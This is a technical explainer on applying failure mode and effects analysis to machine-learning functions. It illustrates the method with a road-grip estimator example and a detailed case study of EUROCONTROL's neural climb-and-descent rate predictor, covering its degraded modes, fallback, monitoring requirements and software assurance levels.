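# Failure mode and effects analysis for machine-learning functions: degraded modes, causes, and requirements for monitoring and fallback

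## What FMEA is, and what changes when the function is learned

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method engineers use to work out, before a system goes into use, how each of its parts could fail and what would follow. A team goes through the system part by part or function by function, listing the failure modes of each, which are the ways it could deviate from its specification. The team then traces each failure mode's effects up to the whole system and its causes back to their origin, and decides which of these chains to work on. The result is a long table with one row per chain. Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and hospitals use FMEA, and engineers have also tried it on learned functions, whose input-output behaviour is fitted to data instead of written as rules.

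FMEA is a less natural fit for learned functions because it was developed around valves, relays and motors, which work until they break. A neural network that estimates a quantity from sensor readings can run exactly as built for years and still give a wrong answer every so often. Whether an FMEA table can cover that kind of failure depends on what is entered in its columns.

### Origins and variants

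The United States military described the procedure in 1949, in MIL-P-1629, as a way to judge how an equipment failure would affect a mission and the people on it. NASA's contractors used versions of it on the Apollo programme in the 1960s, civil aviation got its own guidance in 1967, and Ford brought the method to the car industry in the 1970s, after the scandal over its Pinto.

Teams choose an FMEA variant according to how much of the design exists. A functional FMEA can start before anybody has chosen hardware, because it begins with what the system has to do. Its failure modes are generic: no output, mistimed output, intermittent output, output that is wrong for the current situation, and output that would be wrong in any situation. A design FMEA covers the chosen design, in its most detailed form down to single resistors. A process FMEA covers how the product is made. Barsalou (2022),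 in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, gives the wrong current setting on a welding machine as an example of a cause. A trained model could fit any of these variants. An analyst can treat it as a component whose function may go wrong in operation, or apply a process FMEA to the way it is made (collecting data, labelling, training).

### One row of the worksheet

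Take an electric fuel pump in a car. The entries here are illustrative, but the columns are the usual ones.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and function | Fuel pump: deliver fuel to the engine at the required pressure |
| Failure mode | No flow |
| Effects, from near to far | Fuel pressure drops; engine stalls; car loses drive |
| Severity | 8 |
| Cause | Worn brushes in the pump motor |
| Current prevention | Brush material with a good record in earlier pumps |
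| Occurrence | 3 |
| Current detection | Endurance test on prototypes |
| Detection | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 8 × 3 × 5 = 120 |
| Action, owner, date | Try a brushless motor; a named engineer; a deadline |
| Scores after the action | 8, 2, 5, which gives 80 |

The middle of the row lists a cause, a failure mode and an effect, each one level higher in the system than the last. For example, worn brushes inside the motor (cause) leave the pump delivering nothing (mode), and the car loses drive (effect). As Barsalou also observes, which event counts as the failure mode depends on the level being analyzed. The team that designs the motor would treat the worn brushes as the failure mode, while the dead pump is only a cause to the team that designs the whole car.

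Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity rates the effect, from 1 if nobody would notice it to 10 if it endangers life. Occurrence rates how likely the cause is, given whatever the team already does to prevent it. A high detection score means poor detection, and a team gives a 10 when it has no test that would catch the problem. In a design FMEA, these tests take place before the car reaches a customer. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) stresses that these are relative ratings within a single FMEA, and that the occurrence score in particular may not match how often the cause actually arises.

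The severity in the last line of the table is still 8, because better prevention and better tests do not reduce the harm a failure causes when it happens. Only a different design concept, such as one with a second pump, would lower it.

### The risk priority number and its replacement

The product of the three scores is the risk priority number (RPN). For decades, teams sorted their rows by RPN and worked down from the highest until they ran out of time or money.

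Very different failures can score 120. A failure with severity 4, occurrence 5 and detection 6 also does, although it is a nuisance and a stalled car on a motorway is much more serious. Of the thousand possible combinations of scores, 24 multiply to exactly 120. The scores are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet multiplication treats it as if it were. Quality Digest (2020) gives a more extreme pair, a failure that can kill the customer (10, 8, 3) and one that causes minor annoyance (3, 8, 10), both with an RPN of 240. Practitioners knew about this problem. The older rules required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 whatever its RPN, which was in effect an admission that the RPN was not enough on its own.

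In June 2019 two industry bodies, the American AIAG and the German VDA, dropped the RPN. AIAG (2019) presented their joint handbook as a harmonised seven-step procedure: planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), suppliers to both European and North American carmakers had until then needed to score their work against two different sets of tables. The handbook replaces the RPN with action priority, a lookup table that assigns high, medium or low to each of the thousand combinations of scores. It gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. The five rows below have the same RPN. Their priorities follow from the table as Anackovski and colleagues reproduce it.

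| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | Medium |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 | Low |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 | Low |

With a "high" priority, the team must act or record why the existing controls are good enough. With "medium" it should do so, and with "low" it may. Anackovski and colleagues explain that action priority ranks the need for further action, not the size of the risk. This is why the last row, a failure that could kill somebody, ranks below a stalled engine. If the cause is rare and the tests are good, there may be little left to do. But the low priority in that row depends entirely on the occurrence score of 3 and the detection score of 4. If the detection score were 7 instead, the priority would be high. These two scores are also the hardest to justify for a learned function.

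The practical effect of changing methods is less clear. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores and compared action priority with a rule that requires action at an RPN of 100 or more. Of the 3,199 sets with high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, while 625 sets with low priority had an RPN of 100 or more. The simulation used every score equally often, which no real team does, so the result shows how the methods differ arithmetically but not how they would compare in a factory. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another automotive standard, introduced action priority but, according to Barsalou, lets teams choose between it and the RPN.

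### Monitoring in use

The 2019 handbook also contains a supplement on monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), which probably matters more for learned functions than the new priority table. The fuel pump's detection score of 5 refers to an endurance test before launch. It doesn't cover what happens when a pump stops at 110 kilometres an hour.

In an FMEA-MSR the team looks at that moment. According to Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs*, the analysis depends on whether the system or its user detects the failure when it occurs, and on what happens next. A frequency score replaces occurrence and a monitoring score replaces detection. The severity scale stays the same, but in the software described in ReliaSoft's *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring and System Response (FMEA-MSR)* the team also rates the consequences that remain after the system has responded. For example, if the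 engine controller measures the falling fuel pressure and warns the driver early enough to reach the hard shoulder, the remaining harm is smaller than that of a sudden stall in the fast lane. A warning that comes after the engine has died does not reduce the severity.

*AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (Gray, 2019) describes the supplement, FMEA-MSR, as a link between design FMEA and ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its one exemption is for designs without any monitoring. This is sensible for a bracket but less so for a learned function that nobody thought to monitor, because the missing monitor may be the most important finding.

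### Fault trees

FMEA runs from the parts to the whole and takes one failure at a time, so combinations tend to escape it. Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from a single unwanted event, say a car that loses drive on a motorway, and works down through everything that could bring it about. Under an OR gate any one of the causes is enough. Under an AND gate all of them have to occur together. If two causes A and B are independent, the probabilities are

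P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

A car with two fuel pumps, each with one chance in a thousand of failing on a given trip, would lose both on one trip in a million. That figure holds only if the pumps fail independently. If they share a fuse, a blown fuse takes out both, and the true figure may be far worse. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and a careful fault tree shows the fuse as an event of its own. (System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a newer method that starts from unsafe control actions and does not need a failed part at all.)

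### What a learned function changes

For hardware, the occurrence column has something to stand on. Military analysts extended FMEA with a criticality calculation, in which the expected number of critical failures from one failure mode is

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, t the length of the mission phase, α the share of the part's failures that take this form, and β the probability that the stated effect follows. Values of α are listed in reference books. In one, 55 percent of relay failures are failures to trip, 26 percent are spurious trips and 19 percent are shorts. If a relay fails twice per million hours, the mission phase lasts ten hours and the effect always follows (β = 1), failure to trip contributes 0.55 × 0.000002 × 10, or about one in 90,000.

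Now suppose a car uses a neural network to estimate the road's grip from wheel speeds and a camera image, and the emergency brake uses the estimate to decide how early to act. The formula doesn't apply to the network, which has no parts that wear out and gives the same output for the same input on its first day and in its tenth year. (The processor and memory it runs on can fail, but ordinary rows cover those failures.) Whether the estimate is right depends on the road. The error rate per hour therefore depends on the driving conditions as much as on the network, and two cars with identical software would have different rates in Lapland and Seville.

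Part of this contrast is between hardware and software of any kind, since ordinary software does not wear out either, and it too fails on some inputs and works on others. Learned software is different because errors are normal. A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software can usually find the faulty lines, repair them and expect the failure not to return. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that a trained model seldom reaches correctness even on its test data, so designers have to assume that it will fail periodically. Testing does give an estimate of the error rate, but the guarantee behind that estimate is statistical, and even a perfect estimate might not match the error rate one system has over a finite life.

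The errors also cluster in particular conditions. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones, because that is how they reach a low average error. Gaps in the training data and accidental correlations have the same result. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If the training data for the grip estimator contain few icy roads, its worst errors will cluster on ice, where braking most depends on a correct estimate. They will occur in every car that uses the same network, possibly at the same time.

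When errors cluster, a fault tree that assumes independence can badly underestimate how often components fail together. Suppose that 5 percent of road stretches are icy, and that a manufacturer fits two separately trained grip estimators so that one can check the other. Each overestimates the grip on one icy stretch in five and never errs elsewhere, so each has an overall error rate of 1 percent. An analyst who puts the two under an AND gate and assumes independence gets one joint error in 10,000 stretches. The actual rate is 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one in 500, which is twenty times higher. Even this assumes that the two networks err independently on icy roads. If both learned from the same pictures, they will probably fail on many of the same stretches, and the rate will move towards one in 100. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant models with different training sets, so that disagreement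 can reveal an error. This is good advice, but redundancy prevents fewer joint errors than the independence calculation suggests.

The monitoring score is also harder to justify when the function is learned. A pressure sensor will reveal a dead pump, but checking that a grip estimate lies between 0 and 1 will not reveal that it is wrong. An estimate of 0.8 passes that check on both dry asphalt, where it is ordinary, and black ice, where it is dangerous. Catching the error requires another kind of monitor, such as a detector that checks whether the car is still within the operational domain (the conditions for which the function was designed) or a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input does not resemble the training data. The National Academies are cautious about both. A domain detector that relies on a learned component makes errors of its own. Novelty detection can fail because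 a network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so a new kind of input that differs in some other respect can look familiar. Engineers can measure how well a detector identifies the novel inputs they have collected, but before deployment they cannot test whether those inputs resemble the new ones that will occur in use. The monitoring score therefore rests on much the same kind of evidence as the score for the function being monitored.

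### Is there a new failure mode?

Salay and colleagues address this question because ISO 26262 requires analyses of the FMEA type for car software. They first consider faults, the defects that cause failures. Some faults attributed to neural networks are ordinary software faults. If a neuron changes its connections at random during operation, for example, the defect is in the software that runs the network. Other faults are specific to machine learning, such as a badly chosen network structure, a flaw in the learning algorithm or a poor training set, and engineers can build special tools to find them. But these faults can only raise the error rate, and the resulting failure is always "an incorrect output for some input". Most failures of programmed software also take that form, so Salay and colleagues conclude that failure analysis is no different for a learned component and that the existing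 recommendations of ISO 26262 apply.

This view has considerable merit, because an emergency brake that receives a friction estimate of 0.8 on an icy road will act too late whether the error came from a bug or from too little training data. The FMEA rows for everything downstream of the estimator can therefore stay the same.

The difficulty appears when a team tries to fill in the row for the grip estimator with "wrong output" as the failure mode, because the severity depends on the error. An estimate that is too high can end in a collision. One that is too low makes the car brake early, which irritates the driver and might at worst cause a bump from behind. An error of 0.01 has no effect. By convention the team scores the worst case, which is a 10. For occurrence it has the average error rate from testing, but that average combines the lethal errors with the harmless ones. A network that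 is slightly wrong on one stretch of road in a hundred, all over the country, would get the same score as a network whose errors are equally frequent but all fall on ice. Duration also matters. At fifty estimates a second, smoothing may remove one bad value, but it will not remove an error that lasts as long as the ice does.

Detection is even harder to score. A simple timer catches a missing estimate and a range check catches an estimate of minus 3, but neither catches a plausible estimate that is too high. A single score for the whole row has to average near-certain detection with almost none. With severity 10 and occurrence 3, a detection score of 4 gives a low action priority and a 7 gives a high one, so two competent teams with different errors in mind could reach opposite conclusions.

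The claim of Salay and colleagues therefore holds for types of failure, but an FMEA works at a more detailed level. The standard list of failure modes in functional FMEA already separates missing, late and intermittent outputs from wrong ones. For a learned function, the team must also divide the wrong outputs by the direction and size of the error and by the conditions in which it arises.

The word "incorrect" is also a problem, because a failure mode is a departure from a specification, and nobody has a complete specification for many learned functions. Salay and colleagues make this point elsewhere in the same paper, where they ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only its own examples, while a specification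 covers a possibly infinite set of cases. They also calculated what share of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 would still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of each kind no longer applies. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 26 percent of the verification methods and 97 percent of the testing methods still apply. A team would list these methods under "current detection", so for a neural network that entry will mostly be testing. The grip estimator is a fairly easy case, because physics defines the right answer and somebody can measure it afterwards.

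Salay and Czarnecki also make a distinction that the 2017 argument left out. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers harm that arises without a malfunction, including harm from the limits of an algorithm. An estimator that has learned its data faithfully but overestimates the grip on black ice seems to fall under SOTIF. An FMEA can still include this case, but only if the team counts performance limits as failures.

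One way to divide the row is to use a catalogue of scenarios, which the National Academies favour. The catalogue breaks the operational domain into situations, each with its own accuracy target and error-rate measurements. The grip estimator might have separate rows for ice, wet leaves and a dirty camera lens. Each row's occurrence score would then be based on some data, as long as the team can collect enough test drives on ice.

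## EUROCONTROL's climb and descent predictor: failure modes and degraded service

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has analyzed a real network that predicts the rate at which an aircraft will climb or descend. Like the invented road-grip estimator, it predicts one physical quantity, and other software builds on the prediction. Krastev (2021), in *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation*, applied FMEA to this network as part of a safety support case, which is a provider's argument that its services will still behave as specified after a change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later used the project to illustrate its guidance on machine learning, and published the design and test results in a 2024 concept paper.

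The project was exploratory, and the network seems never to have gone into service. Gheorghe (2024), in *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning*, reports that EUROCONTROL suspended the work because other projects had priority. Cramet (2024), in *AI for the Aviation Network*, lists flight prediction among EUROCONTROL's uses of AI but does not mention this predictor. So probably no record of real failures exists to compare with the analysis.

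### The table the network was to replace

A 4D trajectory gives a flight's position in three dimensions over time. EUROCONTROL's Network Manager, which matches traffic to the capacity of European airspace, computes one as soon as an airline files a flight plan. It repeats the calculation after a delay, a change of route or runway, or a radar report that shows the aircraft off its predicted path. EASA roughly estimates 300 million calculations on a normal day with 30,000 flights, or about 3,500 per second.

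Climb and descent are the weak parts of these trajectories. In the standard physical model,

rate of climb = (T − D) × v × E / (m × g)

where T is thrust, D drag, v airspeed, m the aircraft's mass, g gravitational acceleration, and E the share of the spare power that goes into gaining height instead of speed. If everything else stays equal, an aircraft that is 10 percent heavier climbs about 9 percent more slowly. The trouble is that the Network Manager seldom knows the mass. As Gheorghe explains, airlines keep take-off weights to themselves because competitors could work out from them how an airline operates. Flight plans also lack the speeds an aircraft will fly while climbing and descending.

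The Network Manager works around this problem by using BADA (Base of Aircraft Data), EUROCONTROL's own model of aircraft performance. The full version of BADA solves the equation above for any given mass, but the Network Manager's systems use a simpler version made up of fixed tables. Each table gives one aircraft type's climb and descent rates at each flight level (altitude in hundreds of feet) under default conditions. A fully loaded Airbus A320 on its way to the Canary Islands therefore gets the same climb rate as a half-empty one on a short flight. The developers wanted to learn the rates from how aircraft had actually climbed on past flights.

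### Data and design

The developers took almost three years of archived flights, from January 2018 to September 2020. Radar reports arrive about every 30 seconds and rarely catch an aircraft at a round flight level, so the developers interpolated. Suppose one report puts an aircraft at flight level 196 and the next, 30 seconds later, at 206. It passed level 200 after

30 × (200 − 196) / (206 − 196) = 12 seconds.

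They used these times to calculate the rate in each altitude band, which the network had to predict. They also smoothed the rates with a moving average over five values and discarded cruise segments and flights that climbed and descended several times. According to EASA, they removed rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic, which eliminated about 0.1 percent of 400 million samples. That limit is probably a misprint, because the aircraft in the example climbs at 2,000 feet per minute, which is normal for an airliner.

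Roughly 370 million samples remained. The developers set aside a random 5 percent for testing and used a fifth of the rest to compare versions of the model. They started with some 40 candidate inputs and ranked them by permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become after shuffling one input's values. EASA lists ten inputs for training: the airline, the aircraft type, the aircraft's registration, the day of the year, the latitude and longitude of both airports, the lower edge of the altitude band, and the climb rate in the flight's planned profile. Wind and temperature ranked low and are not among the ten. Gheorghe, however, writes that the developers trained on more than 40 inputs.

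Mass is missing from the list of inputs, so the airline, type and registration presumably stand in for it. That works as long as an airline keeps loading and flying its aircraft as it did before. The planned climb rate comes from the existing calculation with the BADA tables, so the network corrects the old prediction more than it replaces it, and a mistake in the planned profile can affect both predictions.

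The network has six hidden layers, with 512, 512, 256, 256, 128 and 64 neurons. If every neuron connects to all those in the next layer, it has about half a million adjustable weights, and its output is a single number. Training minimised the mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between prediction and reality:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |predicted rate − actual rate|

Gheorghe names the root mean square error instead, which squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root. The discrepancy matters because an FMEA is mostly about large errors, and training on the mean absolute error is more tolerant of an occasional large error if the ordinary ones get smaller. If nine of ten predictions are off by 100 feet per minute and one is off by 2,000, the mean absolute error is 290 feet per minute, while the root mean square error is about 640 because squaring gives the one bad prediction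 more weight.

### Results of the replay

To test the network, the developers replayed past days of traffic through the flow management system, once with the BADA tables and once with the network, and compared the predicted trajectories with those the aircraft flew.

| Day replayed | Average deviation, tables | Average deviation, network | Improvement in average | Improvement in maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
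| 14 February 2020 | 544,428 | 514,225 | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 10 August 2020 | 283,051 | 265,889 | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| 18 December 2020 | 285,194 | 272,071 | 4.6% | 8.5% |

EASA prints these numbers without a unit. Gheorghe, who covers the February and August days, describes them as deviations in flight levels from the flown trajectory. They must be sums over many flights or many points along the trajectories, because 283,051 flight levels is about 28 million feet, or more than 8,000 kilometres, which is impossible for a single flight's deviation. The February figure fits this reading, since it is nearly twice the others and Gheorghe identifies that day as the busiest of the year, just before the pandemic. Neither source explains what the developers then averaged. The percentages hold whatever the unit, but nobody can convert them into feet per flight.

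The February and August days also fall within the period that supplied the training data. Only 18 December falls outside it, and that day shows the smallest gain, 4.6 percent. One day isn't much evidence, but its result is the fairer estimate of the network's gain on new traffic.

The network can improve predictions on average and still make them worse for some flights. Krastev requires only that it improve accuracy "in general". In a note on that phrase, he allows that the old tables may do equally well on some flights, but he does not discuss flights on which they do better.

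### From a climb rate to three services

Curtain, the Network Manager's trajectory software, uses rates from the neural network to build the climb and descent curves of the 4D trajectory. Several larger systems share Curtain, and through them the trajectory reaches three services.

The flight planning service runs on IFPS, which checks flight plans and sends them to the control centres along the route. The flow and capacity management service uses ETFMS, which forecasts how many flights will enter each sector of airspace. If the forecast exceeds what a sector's controllers can handle, flow managers reroute flights or hold them on the ground. The third service, CCAMS, assigns the four-digit transponder codes that radar systems use to identify aircraft. Only 4,096 codes exist, so flights have to reuse them. CCAMS therefore needs a prediction of where each flight will be, and when, to avoid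 giving the same code to two flights that will be in the same area at the same time.

A wrong climb rate can therefore affect all three services at once. This was already true of the BADA tables, because they also feed Curtain. But the network adds a new way for the software to crash. Querying a separate server would be too slow for thousands of calculations a second, so the developers built the network as a library that runs in the same process as the trajectory calculation. EASA calls this process mission-critical, because ETFMS fails if the process fails. A crash in the library, which supplies only one number, could therefore bring down flow management for the whole of Europe.

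### The FMEA and its six degraded modes

Krastev and five colleagues, including a system architect and the leaders of two development teams, carried out a functional FMEA between November 2020 and January 2021. They limited it to the new network module, the modified Curtain and whatever these two affect, and included only failure modes they considered credible. The servers and the operators' procedures did not change.

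The chain of effects stops earlier than it did for the fuel pump because European rules treat the Network Manager as a supporting provider. It has to show that its services behave as specified, while the control centres that use those services assess the danger to aircraft. Krastev's team noted what these users could do about a failure but gave the Network Manager no credit for it. Each failure therefore leads to a degraded mode, a defined state of reduced service. The Network Manager already had a numbered list of these modes, and the team found that failures of the network or of Curtain could cause six of them. The last column gives the team's failure cases, numbered CnD-01 to CnD-10, without the prefix.

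| Service | Degraded mode | Loss of | Failure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight planning | DGM10: incorrect or partial flight plan data | Integrity | 01, 02(1), 04(2), 05, 07, 08, 09, 10 |
| Flight planning | DGM06: total interruption of IFPS | Availability | 02(2), 03, 08 |
| Flow management | DGM15: incorrect demand data, balancing or helpdesk support | Integrity | 02(1), 08, 10 |
| Flow management | DGM11: total interruption of ETFMS | Availability | 02(2), 03, 08 |
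| Code assignment | DGM19: incorrect radar code | Integrity | 02(1), 08, 10 |
| Code assignment | DGM17: total interruption of CCAMS | Availability | 02(2), 03, 08 |

The published document doesn't include descriptions of the numbered cases, because the detailed worksheet was an Excel file embedded in an annex and only its icon remains. EASA reprinted the requirements that came out of the analysis but not the summary table. An outsider can't check how the team described each failure, whether it scored severity or occurrence, or whether it separated wrong rates by direction, size and conditions. CnD-06 and the first half of CnD-04 appear in no row of the summary table. The team may have judged them harmless or left them out by mistake.

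CnD-03 may be a crash of the library, since it only ever interrupts a service. CnD-02 has two halves, one leading to wrong data and the other to an interruption in all three services, so it is probably the same failure on a small and a large scale.

CnD-01, 05, 07, 09 and the second half of CnD-04 are harder to understand because they corrupt only flight plan data. Flow management uses the same Curtain, so one would expect a wrong trajectory to corrupt the demand data too. Perhaps the team thought that a single misplaced flight makes little difference to a count of dozens. If so, the team should have justified that judgment, because it assumes that only one flight is misplaced at a time.

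### A few flights or many

The team classed failures as a loss of integrity or a loss of availability according to how many trajectories they affected. A failure that affects one or a few trajectories is a loss of integrity, meaning the completeness, accuracy and consistency of the output. A failure that affects several, many or all trajectories is a loss of availability. Krastev doesn't give a number that separates "a few" from "several".

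Krastev defines availability as the probability that a service behaves as specified in a given period, so a service that is running but misplaces half of Europe's flights counts as unavailable. This rule also makes practical sense, because a control centre can work around one bad flight plan but cannot rely on any of them if thousands are wrong and nobody knows which.

All three availability modes are total interruptions, but a widespread error becomes an interruption only if a person or the software detects it and stops the service. Krastev seems to have had this in mind, since his monitoring criteria count interruptions that occur when trajectory errors exceed a set rate. Software can count missing predictions and implausible ones, such as a departing aircraft descending at 5,000 feet per minute, but it cannot tell that a plausible rate is wrong, at least until the aircraft has flown.

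The six failure modes have no proper place for plausible but wrong rates that affect many flights. If the network produces such rates for a thousand flights, the number of flights makes the failure a loss of availability, even though the services keep running and distributing the results. "Incorrect demand data" describes the situation well, but under the rule that mode applies only to failures that affect a few flights. Such an event is likely with a learned function, because its errors tend to cluster.

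### From a wrong rate to wrong flow data

A row of the worksheet might read as follows. The degraded mode and the class of loss come from Krastev, and the rest is illustrative.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Predict the climb rate of a departing flight |
| Failure mode | Rate too high but plausible: 2,000 instead of 1,600 feet per minute |
| Effect in Curtain | Climb curve too steep |
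| Effect in ETFMS | Flight counted in the wrong sector |
| Degraded mode | DGM15: incorrect demand data |
| Loss of | Integrity |

The aircraft passes flight level 100 and climbs towards its cruising level, covering seven nautical miles a minute. An upper sector begins at flight level 320, 22,000 feet higher. The aircraft would reach it after 11 minutes and 77 nautical miles at the predicted rate, but takes nearly 14 minutes and 96 nautical miles at its real rate. If a boundary between two regions lies 85 nautical miles from where the aircraft passed flight level 100, the forecast shows it crossing in the upper sector, when it is actually still at about flight level 294 and enters the sector below. ETFMS has therefore counted one flight too many for the upper sector and one too few for the lower.

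If the lower sector can take 40 flights an hour and the forecast is 38, one extra flight makes no difference. But suppose an airline has begun to load its aircraft more heavily at one airport. The network was trained on data from years when the loads were lighter, so it makes the same error for all eight of the airline's departures in that hour. The flow managers take no action because the forecast is 38, but the controllers then have to handle 46 flights. The forecast for the upper sector is too high, so flow managers may hold flights on the ground even though that sector has room for them.

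Eight flights out of 30,000 are clearly "a few", so the rule classifies this failure as a loss of integrity. The same error in two hundred flights spread across Europe and the whole day might count as a loss of availability without overloading anyone. For flow management, the number of wrong trajectories matters less than whether they fall in the same sector at the same time.

Once the aircraft is in the air, radar reports update its predicted trajectory and the error shrinks. But flow managers must decide before departure whether to hold a flight on the ground, when they have only the uncorrected forecast.

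### Why no new degraded mode arises

Krastev concludes that the network introduces no new degraded mode, because the existing modes describe what users receive and not the software that produces it. The fault tree in the Network Manager's baseline safety case also includes only large processes, not the components inside them, so adding a component does not change the tree.

With modes defined this way, the result hardly depends on the component. A module that picked climb rates at random would also produce only wrong data or no data, so an analyst would find no new degraded mode for it either. The conclusion is correct but, like the argument of Salay and colleagues, it concerns only the types of failure. How often a service enters each mode, and how many flights are affected at once, could change a great deal without changing the list of modes.

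The definition of a degraded mode also doesn't clearly cover incorrect predictions from a working network. Krastev attributes the reduced service to "equipment outage or malfunction, staff shortage or procedures becoming inadequate" in abnormal situations. In the example, the network runs as its developers built it but overestimates the climb of one airline's aircraft. There is no outage, and the staff and procedures are in order, so the case fits the definition only if "malfunction" includes a correct computation with a bad result. The team evidently read the word that way, because several of its safety requirements deal with incorrect predictions.

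But someone has to decide when a prediction is incorrect, which Krastev's glossary defines as "inaccurate; wrong". Every predicted climb rate is inaccurate to some degree. Krastev lists causes of error that nobody can predict accurately, such as controllers' instructions during the climb, how the airline wants the aircraft flown, its actual mass, and weather that differs from the forecast. On a strict reading of the definition, the Network Manager's services have therefore been degraded ever since they began using the BADA tables.

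Krastev does consider how the services behave when nothing fails, in a separate chapter where the criterion is whether accuracy improves in general. A network that is more accurate than the tables on average but badly wrong about one airline's departures would meet it. Those errors would count as failures only if an analyst chose to call them malfunctions.

A numerical limit would remove most of the ambiguity. The Network Manager could, for example, treat a climb rate as incorrect if it is more than 20 percent off, and add a degraded mode in which the service keeps running but wrong data affects many flights. With such a limit, the developers could have used their millions of test samples to count how often the network's errors exceeded it and check whether those cases clustered by airline, airport or season.

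## EUROCONTROL's climb and descent predictor: causes, fallback and monitoring

After identifying the failure modes, Krastev's team looked for their causes. Krastev describes this analysis as guided brainstorming with technical staff, who asked how the new network module or the modified Curtain could cause each failure mode in the FMEA. Where it seemed appropriate, they added a safety support requirement, a measure that keeps the services behaving as specified. The FMEA and the brainstorming produced 13 requirements, R-01 to R-13. Five more, R-14 to R-18, concern operation without failures.

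The causes were in the same Excel file as the worksheet, so the published document lacks them too. Many are easy to infer from the requirements. An alarm on prediction time implies that the analysts considered what happens when the network is slow. Other requirements point to exhausted memory, defects in TensorFlow (the open-source library that runs the network) and poor generalisation, where accuracy on the training data does not carry over to new flights.

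The results of brainstorming depend on who takes part. Judging by their job titles, none of the six participants managed traffic flows, and a flow manager might have asked what happens when wrong predictions accumulate in one sector. One participant, François Triboulet, also reviewed the concept paper in which EASA presents the project, so that paper is not an independent check on the analysis.

### Thirteen requirements against failures

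| Purpose | Requirement | Degraded modes it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | R-01: Curtain can calculate the rate another way, for example from the BADA tables | All six |
| Fallback | R-05: rules for when Curtain uses the alternative | Incorrect flight plan data |
| Detection | R-02: the network module returns an error code if it can detect that its prediction is incorrect | Incorrect flight plan data |
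| Detection | R-03: Curtain has means to detect an incorrect prediction | Incorrect flight plan data |
| Detection | R-04: Curtain validates the prediction against set criteria | All three kinds of incorrect data |
| Detection | R-10: a dedicated test refines the validity threshold | All three kinds of incorrect data |
| Timing and resources | R-09: an alarm if a prediction takes too long | All three interruptions |
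| Timing and resources | R-12: monitoring of memory, disk space and processor load in operation | All three interruptions |
| Assurance and tests | R-06: learning assurance for the network module | Incorrect flight plan data |
| Assurance and tests | R-07, R-08: adequate tests of the module, focused tests of TensorFlow | Incorrect flight plan data |
| Assurance and tests | R-11: load tests | All three interruptions |
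| Assurance and tests | R-13: software assurance level 4, as for IFPS and ETFMS | All three kinds of incorrect data |

EUROCONTROL's *Guidance Material* on safety requirements separates measures that prevent a hazard from measures that limit its consequences through detection, protection, recovery or a reduced service. Krastev's list includes both kinds, as well as several of what *Guidance Material* calls demands for safety evidence. For example, a load test shows whether the software is fast enough but does not make it faster.

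The last column is less orderly. The team linked learning assurance and the network tests only to flight plan data, which repeats the unexplained pattern in the FMEA. The only protections listed for the demand forecasts against a badly trained network are the fallback, one validation check with its threshold test, and a general software standard.

The standard in R-13, software assurance level 4 (SWAL4), is the least demanding of the levels that set how rigorously software must be developed. According to *Guidance Material*, the level depends on how severe an effect is (1 is the worst) and how likely that effect is once the software has failed. That likelihood is the probability that the failure gets past the rest of the system and causes a hazard, multiplied by the probability that the hazard then has that effect.

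| Severity of the effect | Level if the effect is very possible | Level if possible | Level if very unlikely | Level if extremely unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 1 (worst) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Severity 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Severity 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Severity 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The product leaves out how often the software fails. For conventional software this does little harm, because disciplined development is supposed to keep failures rare. But suppose the network is badly wrong on 1 percent of 30,000 daily flights, and one such error in 10,000 leads to an overloaded sector, with severity 3. An analyst who looks only at the one in 10,000 would probably choose "very unlikely" and arrive at SWAL4. The yearly number of overloads is

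300 × 365 / 10,000 ≈ 11

and *Guidance Material* reserves "very unlikely" for effects that occur only exceptionally in a system's lifetime. By that definition the right column is at least "possible", which gives SWAL3. Krastev's team took SWAL4 over from the surrounding systems, and the published text contains no separate derivation for the network. A stricter level would not have helped much with the eleven overloads anyway, since careful coding of the library does not make the network's predictions more accurate.

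### Requirements for normal operation

R-14 calls for an "industry recognised technology" such as a deep neural network and suggests TensorFlow. R-16 and R-18 require that the network module and Curtain can exchange requests and predictions. Only R-15 covers how good the predictions must be. It requires correct generalisation, which the Network Manager must verify before operation with real flight plans and improve if necessary. Krastev gives no numerical target for it.

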